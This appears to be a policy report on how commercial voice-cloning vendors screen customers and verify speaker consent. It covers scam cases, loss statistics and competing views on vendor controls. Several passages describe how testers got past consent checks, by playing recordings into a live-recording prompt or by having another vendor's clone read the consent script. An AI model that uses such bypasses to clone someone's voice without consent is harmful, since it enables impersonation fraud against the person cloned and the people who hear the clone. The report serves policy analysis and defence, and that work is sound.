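# Customer Screening and Use Restrictions for Commercial Voice Cloning Services

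## How voice cloning services work and where sellers can intervene

Voice cloning uses machine learning to produce a synthetic voice, or voice clone, that sounds like a particular person saying things the person never said. Companies such as ElevenLabs, Resemble AI, Speechify and LOVO sell cloning as an online service, where the customer uploads a recording, types some text and gets back an audio file. Audiobook publishers, film dubbers and people who are losing their speech to illness use such services, but so do criminals. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to four of these vendors to ask what they do to keep scammers out (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Vendors' options for preventing misuse depend a good deal on how the technology works and the form in which people buy it.

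### From recording to clone

Voice cloning starts with reference audio, a sample of the target's speech that can be very short. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech produced a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. McAfee sells protection against scams, and match scores depend on the software that computes them, so the test supports only the conclusion that a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice.

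Software then turns the sample into a numerical description of the speaker, a speaker embedding. This is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the sound. The network has learned, from recordings of many people, to give nearly the same list for two clips of one person, whatever the words, and different lists for different people. To compare two voices, one takes the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*:

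cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result runs from −1 to 1, and more similar voices score higher. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) compared lists of 192 numbers in this way to find, for each of 220 speakers, the other speaker with the most similar voice. These pairs scored 0.6 on average.

Speaker verification, software that estimates whether two recordings come from the same person, works with embeddings of this kind. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) describes an early cloning system, SV2TTS, that took its embeddings from a speaker-verification network and could mimic a new voice from a few seconds of audio. A good cloning model reproduces the features that a verification system measures. This makes a voice a poor password for a bank account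 and causes problems for any vendor that wants to use speaker verification to check consent.

In the last step, generation, a second model uses the text and the embedding to predict how pitch and energy should change from moment to moment, and a third component turns the prediction into a sound wave. Some newer designs, beginning with the Microsoft research model VALL-E, drop the separate embedding. They convert the reference clip into a string of audio codes and continue the string in the same voice, much as a chatbot continues a text. Neither design needs retraining for a new person. Barrington and colleagues cloned all 220 of their speakers through ElevenLabs' programming interface, giving it each person's answers to two prompts and then transcripts of the other things they wanted the clone to say. ElevenLabs offered this kind of cloning for as little as $5 a month.

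### What vendors sell

These steps alone produce an instant clone. For a professional clone, the customer supplies a much longer recording and the vendor trains the model further on it, which captures habits of rhythm and accent that a few seconds of audio cannot contain. Vendors often check professional clones more strictly, but scammers seldom need one, because a panicked 30-second phone call does not require studio quality.

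Typing is clumsy in a live call. With voice conversion, the user speaks instead, and the software replaces the voice while keeping the words and timing. It is now fast enough for conversation. Researchers at the security firm NCC Group, whom Hassan quotes in the Joint Economic Committee letters, called this "a key requirement" for voice phishing (fraud by telephone) and found the tools within reach of people with little money or skill. A text-to-speech vendor receives the script before generating any audio and can refuse it, but a vendor of live conversion would have to recognise the words as the customer speaks them and break off the call midway.

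Many services also offer ready-made voices. ElevenLabs has thousands in dozens of languages and lets customers design new ones, while LOVO has more than 500. These voices can be used for fraud because someone posing as a bank's security department, or as an admirer on a dating app, doesn't need to sound like a particular person. A consent check doesn't prevent this, because the actor behind the voice, if there is one, has presumably already consented.

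All of these services are hosted, which means the model stays on the vendor's servers and every request passes through them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without an account or a vendor. Sharma and colleagues judge that recent open models have brought state-of-the-art quality to local machines.

### Misuse, and the uses that controls could burden

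In a family-emergency scam, the caller claims that a relative is in trouble and needs money. One morning in May, a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico over five hours while her daughter was at work, Arshad reports. Hassan's letters describe a New York man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families with a similar story. In testimony to a Senate committee, Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, traced this type of scam back to February 2020, when a Pennsylvania attorney nearly sent $9,000 in bail money for a "son" before the real son called (Ferraro, 2026, *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*). In most of these cases, the evidence of cloning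 is that the victim recognized the voice. The published accounts do not name the tool used, so it is hard to know how many of the calls involved a commercial vendor.

Criminals make more money by impersonating executives. In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 on instructions from someone he believed was his boss, and in 2020 a Hong Kong bank manager authorised $35 million in transfers after a cloned voice posed as a client. In the best-known case, the engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million in 2024. That fraud involved a video call full of fake colleagues and fifteen payments, so a voice vendor could have supplied only part of the deception. Criminals also imitate officials, and in July 2026 the FBI issued a notice describing AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI leader appears to send fraud victims to a counterfeit version of the bureau's complaints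 site.

A robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the January 2024 primary. A high school athletic director used a clone to fake a recording of his principal making racist remarks. Cloned voices have also got past automated voice checks. Hassan cites cases at banks, and Sharma and colleagues cite research attacks on WeChat and Amazon's Alexa. In their own study, Sharma and colleagues identified 82 distinct risks from 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from US participants and 2,221 Reddit discussions. Many of these risks have little to do with fraud. Voice actors, for instance, worry about companies that copy their voices without permission or pay.

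Ferraro also mentions beneficial uses in art, education and accessibility. A badly designed control could do the most harm in accessibility. A person with motor neurone disease, or one about to lose the larynx to cancer, can use a clone to go on speaking in their own voice through a device. If a vendor required the speaker to read a fresh sentence aloud as proof of consent, most customers would find that a minor nuisance, but someone who had already lost their speech and had only old home videos to upload could not do it. Researchers have unusual needs too. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes a team that used a commercial system to clone the voices of twelve people, six of them with the voice disorder dysphonia, from about a minute of speech each. The team wanted to see whether clones could substitute for scarce patient recordings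 in training and early clinical research.

### What the loss figures count

The two official figures nearest to the subject, both American and both for 2025, measure something else.

The larger figure is the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to impostor scams, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). In these scams, a criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts, and the first contact may be a text, call, email, social media message or search result. Nearly $1 billion of the total went to fake businesses and about $920 million to fake government bodies. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of fake texts about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice, according to an FTC consumer alert (2026). For fraud in general, email was the most common method of contact in 2024, ahead of the telephone, in the FTC's database of reports from consumers,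 law enforcement and other bodies. The $3.5 billion therefore includes losses from calls with cloned or ordinary voices and from a great deal of fraud that involved no call.

The smaller figure, $893 million, comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is the total lost in 22,364 complaints labeled "AI related", out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. Staff applied the label only where the person complaining had mentioned AI, according to the trade publication PPC Land. About 71% of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams, where the AI may be a chatbot that writes messages or a fake video of a celebrity. Business email compromise, which includes orders from a false chief executive, accounts for $30 million. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, the calls from a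 supposed relative in trouble, at just over $5 million, but does not make clear whether that covers every such call or only those in which the victim suspected AI. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), which announced Hassan's letters to the companies, cites the $893 million as a figure for AI scams "in general".

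Complaints can undercount or overcount scams that use AI. Victims who don't suspect AI leave it out of their complaints, which the FBI thinks happens often, but a frightened parent may also mistake an accomplice sobbing on a bad line for an AI voice. Surveys can include victims who never report. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 US adults and estimated, Arshad writes, that 15 million Americans lost roughly $68 billion to scams in 2025, over four times the $16 billion in fraud losses reported to the FTC. About 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, but that figure again covers every kind of AI and depends on the victim having noticed it. Ferraro cites another survey, in which the call-screening company Hiya estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a call with a deepfake voice within a year. That estimate also depends on detection, because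 respondents could count only the calls they believed were fake.

### How well people recognise a clone

Listeners recognise voice clones poorly, according to a 2025 paper by Barrington and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers ran two experiments with 604 listeners and 220 ElevenLabs clones.

In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people whom the researchers had paired because they sounded alike, the median was 11%, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

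The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Earlier studies had found accuracies between 70% and 80%, but they used synthetic speech from less advanced systems.

The participants were calm and listened to strangers' voices, mostly in clips of a few seconds, and longer clips made the second task easier. Nobody has tested a mother who hears her daughter scream, and it is unclear whether familiarity would help or mislead her. A parent knows the voice far better than any paid volunteer does, but Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know.

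Newer work reports similar findings. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes an experiment in which clones sounded as realistic to listeners as human recordings. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study that found people classified real and AI voices significantly better than chance. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how real a voice sounds and the second how often listeners classify it correctly. The listeners who missed four clones in ten also did better than chance. Hyun advises families to agree on a code word, which works however good the clone is, but only if they agree on it before the call.

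### Five points at which a vendor can act

A vendor can intervene earlier than that, at five points, and Hassan's questions to ElevenLabs touch on all of them.

1. At sign-up, the vendor can find out who the customer is and what they want the service for. This is customer vetting, or "know your customer" in the language of banking. Hassan asked whether customers must explain their reason for cloning a voice, and whether contracts settle who is liable for misuse.

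2. When the customer creates a clone, the vendor can ask for evidence that the speaker agrees. The weakest form is self-attestation, a ticked box by which customers declare that they have the right to use the voice. Consent verification goes further, for instance by having the speaker read out a unique script in real time. The vendor can also compare the sample with a blocked-voice list of people it refuses to clone, which ElevenLabs calls "no-go voices". Such a list suits presidents and film stars. No one can draw up a list of everybody's daughter.

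3. During generation, the vendor can enforce use restrictions, meaning rules on what a customer may have the voice say. It might look for phrases common in scams, or for a speaker who claims to be calling from a bank or government office. This is the first point at which the vendor can catch misuse of a ready-made voice by its content.

4. In the output, the vendor can place a watermark, an inaudible signal that a detector can pick up later, or attach provenance metadata, signed information about how the file came into being. Neither prevents a call. They help someone who already has the recording and wants to know where it came from, so it matters who has access to the detector, and Hassan asked whether the public does or only the police.

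5. Once abuse comes to light, the vendor can close the account, try to keep the same person from opening another, and pass what it knows to the police. Hassan asked how many users ElevenLabs had banned for scams. She also asked how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected before the clone existed, and how many only afterwards. Those last two numbers would give a rough idea of how often the checks at creation fail, at least for the clones that somebody noticed.

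## Three views of what vendor controls can achieve

Consumer advocates, vendors and security researchers disagree about how much misuse a vendor can prevent at these five points. Consumer advocates want every vendor to confirm the speaker's consent and identify its customers, because they consider both checks cheap and feasible. ElevenLabs prefers to combine several imperfect safeguards and reserve the more demanding ones for riskier cases, so that honest customers hardly notice them. Some security researchers and policy analysts expect determined offenders to use tools that no vendor controls, so they would put most of the effort into telephone networks and other places where scams reach their victims.

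The three groups often have different offenders in mind. Someone who pays $5 for the first service that turns up in a search is much easier to stop than someone willing to install software and learn to use it.

### A minimum for every vendor

In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, announced that four of the six vendors it had examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Two months later Justin Brookman, its director of technology policy, testified before a Senate subcommittee. His statement, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), lists seven recommendations to vendors:

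1. Confirm that the speaker consents, for example by having customers upload a recording of a unique script.
2. Collect credit card details as well as names and email addresses, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer.
3. Watermark generated audio, and update the method as research advances.
4. Offer a tool that detects audio made with the company's own products.
5. Detect and block unauthorised clones of influential people, such as celebrities and politicians.
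6. Build in "semantic guardrails", filters that flag and block phrases common in scams and other harmful material, such as sexual content.
7. Consider supervising the cloning instead of selling it as a do-it-yourself product. Vendors might also restrict access to the finished voice model and settle by contract who is liable for misuse.

Vendors need only "consider" the seventh, which would change the business more than the other six combined. None of the seven covers what a vendor should do about a customer it has caught breaking the rules.

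The Consumer Federation of America, an association of nearly 250 consumer groups, makes the argument about cost most directly. In July 2026 it asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared, calls basic identity checks "widely available and commercially affordable", giving as examples confirming an email address or phone number and submitting an identity document. To verify the speaker's consent, it suggests a live audio or video confirmation from the speaker, a confirmation sent from the speaker's own account, or software that tests whether a live person is talking.

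The evidence for these claims about cost and feasibility is thin. The complaint cites a guide from ComplyCube, which sells identity checks, on price and a guide from Kukarella, which sells AI voice tools, on consent. The price of a check also doesn't account for customers who give up halfway through sign-up. The three identity checks differ greatly in strength. Anyone can confirm an email address under a false name, but a passport scan reveals a good deal about honest customers and would put some of them off.

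The advocates' moral argument is stronger. A person whose voice a scammer clones is usually not a customer of the vendor, has agreed to nothing and cannot opt out. The person who answers the call cannot opt out either. Only the vendor deals with the offender before the clone exists, so the advocates think the vendor should bear responsibility. Ben Winters, who directs the Consumer Federation of America's work on AI and data privacy, said in its announcement of the complaint (2026) that companies could not release such tools without meaningful safeguards and then "claim no responsibility" for the fraud. In written testimony to the Senate Committee on Aging the same day, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), he asked Congress to require authentication and consent safeguards before a company lets users clone a real person's voice.

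Winters wants companies to be compelled because he does not expect them to accept this responsibility voluntarily. Brookman shares that doubt for an economic reason. He argues that online companies spend too little on stopping abuse partly because many of them earn money from it, including the fees that fraudsters pay to use the companies' tools. Some vendors have also encouraged questionable uses. PlayHT and Speechify both suggested prank calls in their marketing, according to Claburn, who covered the Consumer Reports study for the technology news site *The Register* in March 2025.

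Advocates of a minimum standard know that free cloning software exists. Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, the policy analyst who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged that it complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better. In *Hi mom, it's me*, an article in the identity-technology trade publication Biometric Update, she claims only that vendors have techniques to make cloning someone's voice "a bit harder".

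How much it helps to make misuse "a bit harder" depends on who the offenders are. Brookman told the senators that in the vast majority of the cases he had described, offenders used commercial AI tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. That is plausible for opportunists, but he names the tool in only one of the voice cases, the fake Biden robocall, whose makers used ElevenLabs.

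Brookman's testimony is also mixed on how useful voice cloning is. Early on he says that the products have "many legitimate uses", including audio editing, film dubbing and narration. Later he places the voice companies that Consumer Reports assessed among those whose products are likely to be used mainly for harm. He says such tools have "limited positive use cases", that the companies owe the public heightened precautions, and that the tools perhaps should not be on the market at all. The case for a basic consent check holds under either description, because a check that takes little effort is worth having even on a useful product. The case for going much further depends on the second description, which audiobook publishers and people losing their speech would dispute.

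### Several safeguards, matched to risk

ElevenLabs says on its *Safety* web page that it wants to "maximize friction for bad actors" while giving legitimate users "a seamless experience". It concedes that its safeguards will sometimes block honest people and sometimes miss dishonest ones, so it uses several in sequence, each meant to catch what the previous one missed.

Before ElevenLabs releases a model, its staff try to make it produce harmful output. The company vets customers at sign-up, blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk" voices, and requires what it calls technological verification before a customer can make a professional clone. While customers use the service, the company uses software classifiers and human reviewers to detect violations, and the public can report suspicious audio. It bans serious or persistent offenders and refers illegal activity to law enforcement.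 It also supports the C2PA standard for provenance metadata and offers a public tool that estimates whether a clip came from its service. These measures include most of what Brookman asks for, as well as bans and law enforcement referrals, which are not on his list.

Layering several checks can stop most dishonest customers even when each check is weak. Suppose a vendor has three checks and each misses 40% of dishonest customers. If the checks fail independently of one another, only 6.4% of those customers (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three. But errors against honest customers also accumulate. If each check wrongly stops 1% of them, the three together stop about 3%, which is tens of thousands of people for a service with millions of users. This is a reason to apply the strict checks only where the risk is high.

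The 6.4% figure depends on the three checks failing independently, which is a generous assumption. A scammer with a stolen credit card, a clip of someone who isn't famous and a script that avoids obvious phrases could get past sign-up, the blocked-voice list and the text filter. Someone who prepares well enough to pass one check is more likely than other dishonest customers to pass the next, so the share that gets past all three would be higher. ElevenLabs admits to both kinds of error on its safety page but publishes no rate for either, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company comes to the ideal case.

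It is also hard to judge risk correctly. The page promises technological verification for professional clones, which protects a voice actor from a very accurate copy, but a family-emergency scam needs only an instant clone. Biometric Update does list a "voice CAPTCHA", which usually requires the user to read a text aloud, among the safeguards that ElevenLabs named in reply to Consumer Reports. ElevenLabs charges by subscription, so it has a commercial reason to value a smooth sign-up and is not a neutral judge of how much friction is too much. Its argument for low friction can still be sound, as the patient with only old home videos shows.

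Some companies have applied the same reasoning about risk more strictly and withheld the product from the general public. Claburn reports that Microsoft chose not to release VALL-E 2, the successor to the research model described earlier, because people might use it to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker. OpenAI had limited access to its cloning system, Voice Engine. Both restrictions were in place in March 2025. Brookman's seventh recommendation would also tend to limit access, because a vendor that supervises each clone must choose whom to work with.

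A company that selects its customers has fewer of them to watch and can ask each one more questions, instead of guessing a stranger's intentions from a line of text. The burden falls on people who have good reasons to clone a voice but no institution behind them, such as a patient who wants to preserve a failing voice before surgery. A cautious company also protects the public only from its own product. A scammer turned away by OpenAI loses very little while other vendors sell instant clones for a few dollars a month.

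### Defences beyond the vendor

Eric Rescorla, an internet security researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the existence of alternatives. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he tells legislators that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users" because they can run open models, which accept any request and are already good enough for many purposes. He argues that governments should therefore concentrate on what happens after someone has made the harmful material.

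Rescorla attributes fraud with cloned voices and faces to a weakness in how people identify each other at a distance. Private individuals have no widely accepted, secure way to prove their identity to each other online, so they rely on faces and voices, which AI can now copy. Better conduct by vendors would not solve that problem.

He proposes three improvements. Telephone companies should make more use of STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which the caller's company attaches a digital signature to the calling number and the recipient's company checks it. New systems should also let callers prove their name, perhaps with a digital driving licence. Phones should show more clearly when a call is unauthenticated. As authenticated calls become the norm, these warnings can become more insistent, as browser warnings about insecure sites did.

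Rescorla expects no complete or easy solution, because fraudsters were already successful before they had AI. A signature on a phone number does not prove who is speaking, and a caller can explain an unfamiliar number by saying "I lost my phone and need money." Digital licences are not yet widely used, and accepting one takes some technical skill.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position for a different reason. They argue that a model usually cannot distinguish good uses from bad because it lacks the context. A phishing email looks like an ordinary email, and the harm lies in the linked web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. They would therefore place most defences where attackers use the output,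 which for phishing means email scanners and lists of malicious links.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss voice cloning, but their argument carries over easily to rules about scripts, because a radio dramatist and a scammer might submit the same plea for bail money. The argument works less well against consent checks. In a note on fake intimate images, they point out that a model cannot determine whether a request is consensual. A vendor, however, can ask the person concerned before the model generates anything. This check supplies some of the missing context from outside the model, so it fits their general advice better than it first appears to.

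Other policy analysts have taken up the argument, again about AI in general. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* calls many criticisms of controls on models compelling, including those of Narayanan and Kapoor, but aims to structure the debate without settling it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket statements in either direction. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

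### Common ground

The positions are closer in practice than the slogans suggest, with more agreement about tracing offenders than about stopping them in advance. Rescorla calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective", which is not far from Gedye's "a bit harder". Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in hosted services because the company can review an account's past requests for misuse. An analyst who can examine hundreds of requests, and perhaps compare them with an actual scam, can identify misuse much more easily than a filter that must judge each request as it arrives. The prospect of suspension or prosecution might also deter some offenders. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Brookman wants card details for much the same purpose, and ElevenLabs already says that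 it investigates accounts and reports crimes.

The consumer groups want many measures aimed at companies other than the vendors. Winters describes a "scam stack" of data brokers who sell details about likely victims, phone and advertising services that deliver the scam, and banks and payment companies that move the money. He says no "silver bullet" exists and asks for measures at each level, including duties for platforms that carry scam advertisements and short holds on suspicious transfers so that banks can review them before the money is gone.

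Families can also agree on a code word, as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommend. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, gives the same advice and calls technical solutions important but "only part of the answer".

Stories that Consumer Reports collected from its members show how uneven such defences are. A parent in Minnesota who heard a daughter crying hysterically checked a location-sharing app and saw that she was at home. A grandparent in New York went to the bank for $5,000 after a call from a "grandson". The teller said that it was a scam, but the grandparent was sure of the voice and didn't believe the teller. Consumer Reports did not establish whether AI had produced either voice, but the second story suggests that banks may not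 be able to make up for what vendors fail to do, because customers may already be convinced when they reach the counter.

The remaining dispute is mostly about who should bear the burden of guarding against misuse. Consent checks cost vendors money and take up honest customers' time. Defences elsewhere spread the burden over phone companies, banks and everyone who answers a telephone, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this burden on the rest of society is great. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, but see no legal tool to make them.

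### The factual questions that divide them

The consumer groups' programme depends above all on whether vendors can verify consent. Having someone read a unique script aloud is evidence of consent only if the vendor can tell a live speaker from a clone, and the right speaker from an accomplice. If software can do that reliably and at low cost, vendors have little excuse for relying on a ticked box. If a scammer can pass the check with a clone made elsewhere, it inconveniences honest customers without stopping the scammer.

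Customer vetting might deter misuse or help investigators afterwards, and each effect needs its own evidence. Keeping a credit card on file may deter a disgruntled employee who wants to smear his boss. It will do little to deter a gang abroad that uses stolen cards, and those cards may not help the police identify the gang. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that no reliable evidence showed how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

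The value of watermarks and provenance metadata is similarly uncertain. A mark is useful only if it survives what happens to the audio after it leaves the vendor, including transmission over a phone line and deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Rescorla sees theoretical reasons to think an unremovable watermark may be impossible. Brookman accepts that criminals will try to remove the marks or switch to services that don't add them, but he still sees value in binding the companies and users that the law can deter, and he hopes the methods will improve.

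The deepest disagreement is about displacement, the move of blocked users to another tool. Let *h* be the share of cloned-voice fraud that passes through hosted vendors, *b* the share of this that better controls would block, and *d* the share of the blocked fraud that goes ahead anyway with another tool. Total cloned-voice fraud then falls by

*h* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

In an invented example, vendors host 80% of the fraud and block half of it. If three-quarters of the blocked fraud moves elsewhere, the total falls by 10%. If only a quarter moves, it falls by 30%. Two people can therefore agree about how well a consent check works and still disagree about whether to require it. *d* is close to 1 for Rescorla's "sophisticated users" but may be low for Brookman's opportunists. The formula assumes that the substitute is as good as the original. If it is slower or less convincing, vendor controls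 achieve somewhat more than the formula suggests.

Researchers have long neglected this comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reviews earlier studies for evidence of marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what closed models and other technology already make possible. One of these studies, a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone, clearly identified the threat of voice cloning scams. But it described two companies' defences with little analysis of whether they worked, and it hardly compared open models directly with the alternatives.

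Finally, someone has to enforce any duty placed on vendors. In Consumer Reports' petition announcement, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, Gedye calls on the FTC and state officials to investigate vendors with weak guardrails. Brookman told the Senate that the FTC had 1,221 full-time staff for consumer protection and competition together, down from 1,746 in 1979, and that its chairman expected further cuts. American regulators can easily reach Speechify, which has its headquarters in Miami. But customers turned away by a stricter Speechify could go to a vendor in a country that ignores those regulators, and the victim would be no better off than if the voice had been cloned with a downloaded model.

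## Can a vendor confirm that the speaker consented?

A vendor usually does not know the person whose voice a customer wants to clone. To confirm consent, the vendor must establish that this person is taking part in the request, knows about the clone and agrees to it. Software can help confirm that the person is taking part, but confirming that they know and agree depends on what they have read, said or signed. Vendors' methods range from a ticked box to a signed contract, and even the stricter ones rule out only some ways of faking consent.

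### The ticked box

Under self-attestation the vendor checks nothing, and a scammer can tick the box as easily as a publisher.

For a study published in March 2025, Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice at six services, using recordings publicly available online. Brookman told the senators that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and LOVO asked the researchers only to tick a box or make a similar statement, and that the researchers easily made a clone at all four. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, while the others were free.

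Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarizes the study, explains that Consumer Reports picked companies whose practices differed, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market. Some of the companies did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, but the central finding doesn't depend on company answers because the researchers made the clones themselves.

The news site Proof News had found much the same in June 2024, in *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*. Its reporters tried eight tools, and most required only an account, an audio sample and a ticked box. LOVO's terms of service required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a customer cloned, but its website required only the ticked box and offered an optional form for the voice owner's contact details. Making the form compulsory and writing to the voice owner would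 have given LOVO a weak consent check, because a scammer could have entered their own address.

A consent checkbox gives the vendor no information about the speaker, but it still has some value. A customer who assumed that any voice on YouTube was free to use may read it and stop. It also creates a record, so a customer who lied can't easily plead ignorance, and the vendor has clear grounds to close the account.

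Of the six services, only PlayHT is known to have closed. Meta bought the company behind it in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Meta acquires voice generator startup PlayAI*), and The AI Map's *Play.ht Shut Down* (2026) quotes the notice "We have shut down the service." In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America found that Speechify still had customers tick a box and showed them a script to read, but did not check that they had read it. The March 2025 study appears to be the latest detailed outside test of consent checks at the other four services, any of which may have changed its checks since.

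### Live recordings and set scripts

Resemble AI and Descript required more than a ticked box. Resemble made customers record the audio for their first clone in real time instead of uploading a file. The researchers got around this by playing a recording of their colleague into the microphone, which shows that a live-recording rule does not prove the speaker is present.

The rule may lower the quality of an impostor's clone. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the clone the researchers obtained this way was not a "compelling" impersonation. Playing a clip through a speaker and recording it again adds echo and noise, and cloning systems can be sensitive to both. Better equipment or a less sensitive model would reduce the loss of quality.

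Descript made the customer read out a consent statement. Old recordings of the speaker are very unlikely to contain that statement, so playing one back no longer works. But another cloning tool can still produce the statement in the speaker's voice.

Published accounts of these two checks conflict. Brookman's testimony says both Descript and Resemble required a specific phrase, while NBC Miami and IT Brew mention a phrase only at Descript. The news accounts are probably right about Resemble, because the researchers passed its check with existing audio of their colleague, which would not have contained a phrase Resemble chose. The two outlets also differ on how well Descript's check worked. NBC Miami called it "somewhat effective" and hard to fake except with a clone from another service, while IT Brew stressed how easily someone could use such a clone.

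In 2024, Descript and the video-editing service Veed both used speech recognition to confirm that customers had read the required text. Proof News reporters used another vendor's tool to read the text aloud, and both services accepted the audio.

Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called this "an unrealistic use case", arguing that anyone able to fake the statement already has a clone and gains nothing by making another at a service that asks for more information. This argument is convincing for a scammer who needs one usable clone for one telephone call. It is less convincing if the second service offers something the first lacks, such as more natural speech, another language or live voice conversion. It also implies that a careful vendor's script protects the public only as long as other tools block attempts to generate it.

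### How software compares two voices

Speech recognition can confirm the words but not who spoke them. If the customer supplies other recordings to build the clone from, the vendor also has to check that the reader is the person in those recordings. Speaker verification does this by comparing embeddings and accepts the reader if the similarity score is at least a threshold *t*.

No threshold separates all pairs correctly. One person's recordings differ with mood, health and microphone, and some strangers sound alike. This leads to two kinds of error:

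false accept rate = different-speaker pairs scoring *t* or more / all different-speaker pairs

false reject rate = same-speaker pairs scoring below *t* / all same-speaker pairs

A higher threshold reduces false accepts and increases false rejects. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates match.

*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) reports that modern speaker verification systems have equal error rates below 1% on VoxCeleb, a standard collection of celebrity speech. Error rates can be far higher when people change how they speak. The paper cites an experiment in which ten female voice actors performed the same text in five character styles. A system with an equal error rate of 0.81% on VoxCeleb reached 2.60% when both clips were in the same style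 and 25.10% when the styles differed.

A milder version of this problem arises when a narrator uploads a lively audiobook performance and then reads a consent sentence flatly into a laptop. The software may therefore be least reliable for professional performers, who have good reasons to license a clone and a lot to lose from an unauthorised one.

Speaker matching is also less accurate when recordings come from different sessions. Kato collected about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese voice actors and used software to identify the actor in each clip. The best combination of systems was wrong about 2.6% of the time. When the clips came from different sessions, the error rate was still 13.0% after corrections. Identifying one person among 1,168 is much harder than comparing two recordings, so a vendor should expect lower error rates than these. But a consent reading always comes from a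 new session, so a vendor that tests its check on two halves of the same recording will underestimate its error rate.

### A fresh phrase in a matching voice

Another weakness of a fixed consent statement is that someone who obtains one good recording of it can reuse it. Some newer designs instead generate a new sentence for each request.

In October 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, published a demonstration of such a "voice consent gate", described in its *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes two short sentences for the speaker to read aloud. The first states consent and names the cloning model. The second is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of speech sounds. If speech recognition finds that the spoken words match the script, the system builds the clone from that recording. Hugging Face recommends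 accepting audio only from a microphone, so that nobody can upload an edited file.

Because the clone is made from the consent recording, its voice is the one that gave consent, and the system needs no speaker verification. Someone who fakes the reading with another tool gets only a copy of that tool's copy. The wording also makes it harder to trick people, as a reader pointed out in the comments. A stranger could get somebody to record a few sentences about coffee, but would find it harder to explain why one of them is about agreeing to voice cloning. The system has only a few seconds of speech to work from, which suits instant clones better than professional ones. Hugging Face also describes a variant that uses other recordings of the speaker, which requires somebody to check that the voices match.

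Alania-2, a Turkish speech system that PatientDesk AI sells through an online service, checks for the speaker's consent when a customer makes a professional clone from one to five minutes of speech (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, *Alania-2*, 2026). The speaker reads aloud in the browser a random sentence that the system draws from about three million combinations. The sentence expires after 15 minutes. Speech recognition must find the right words, and the speaker's embedding must match the uploaded recordings with a score of at least 0.45.

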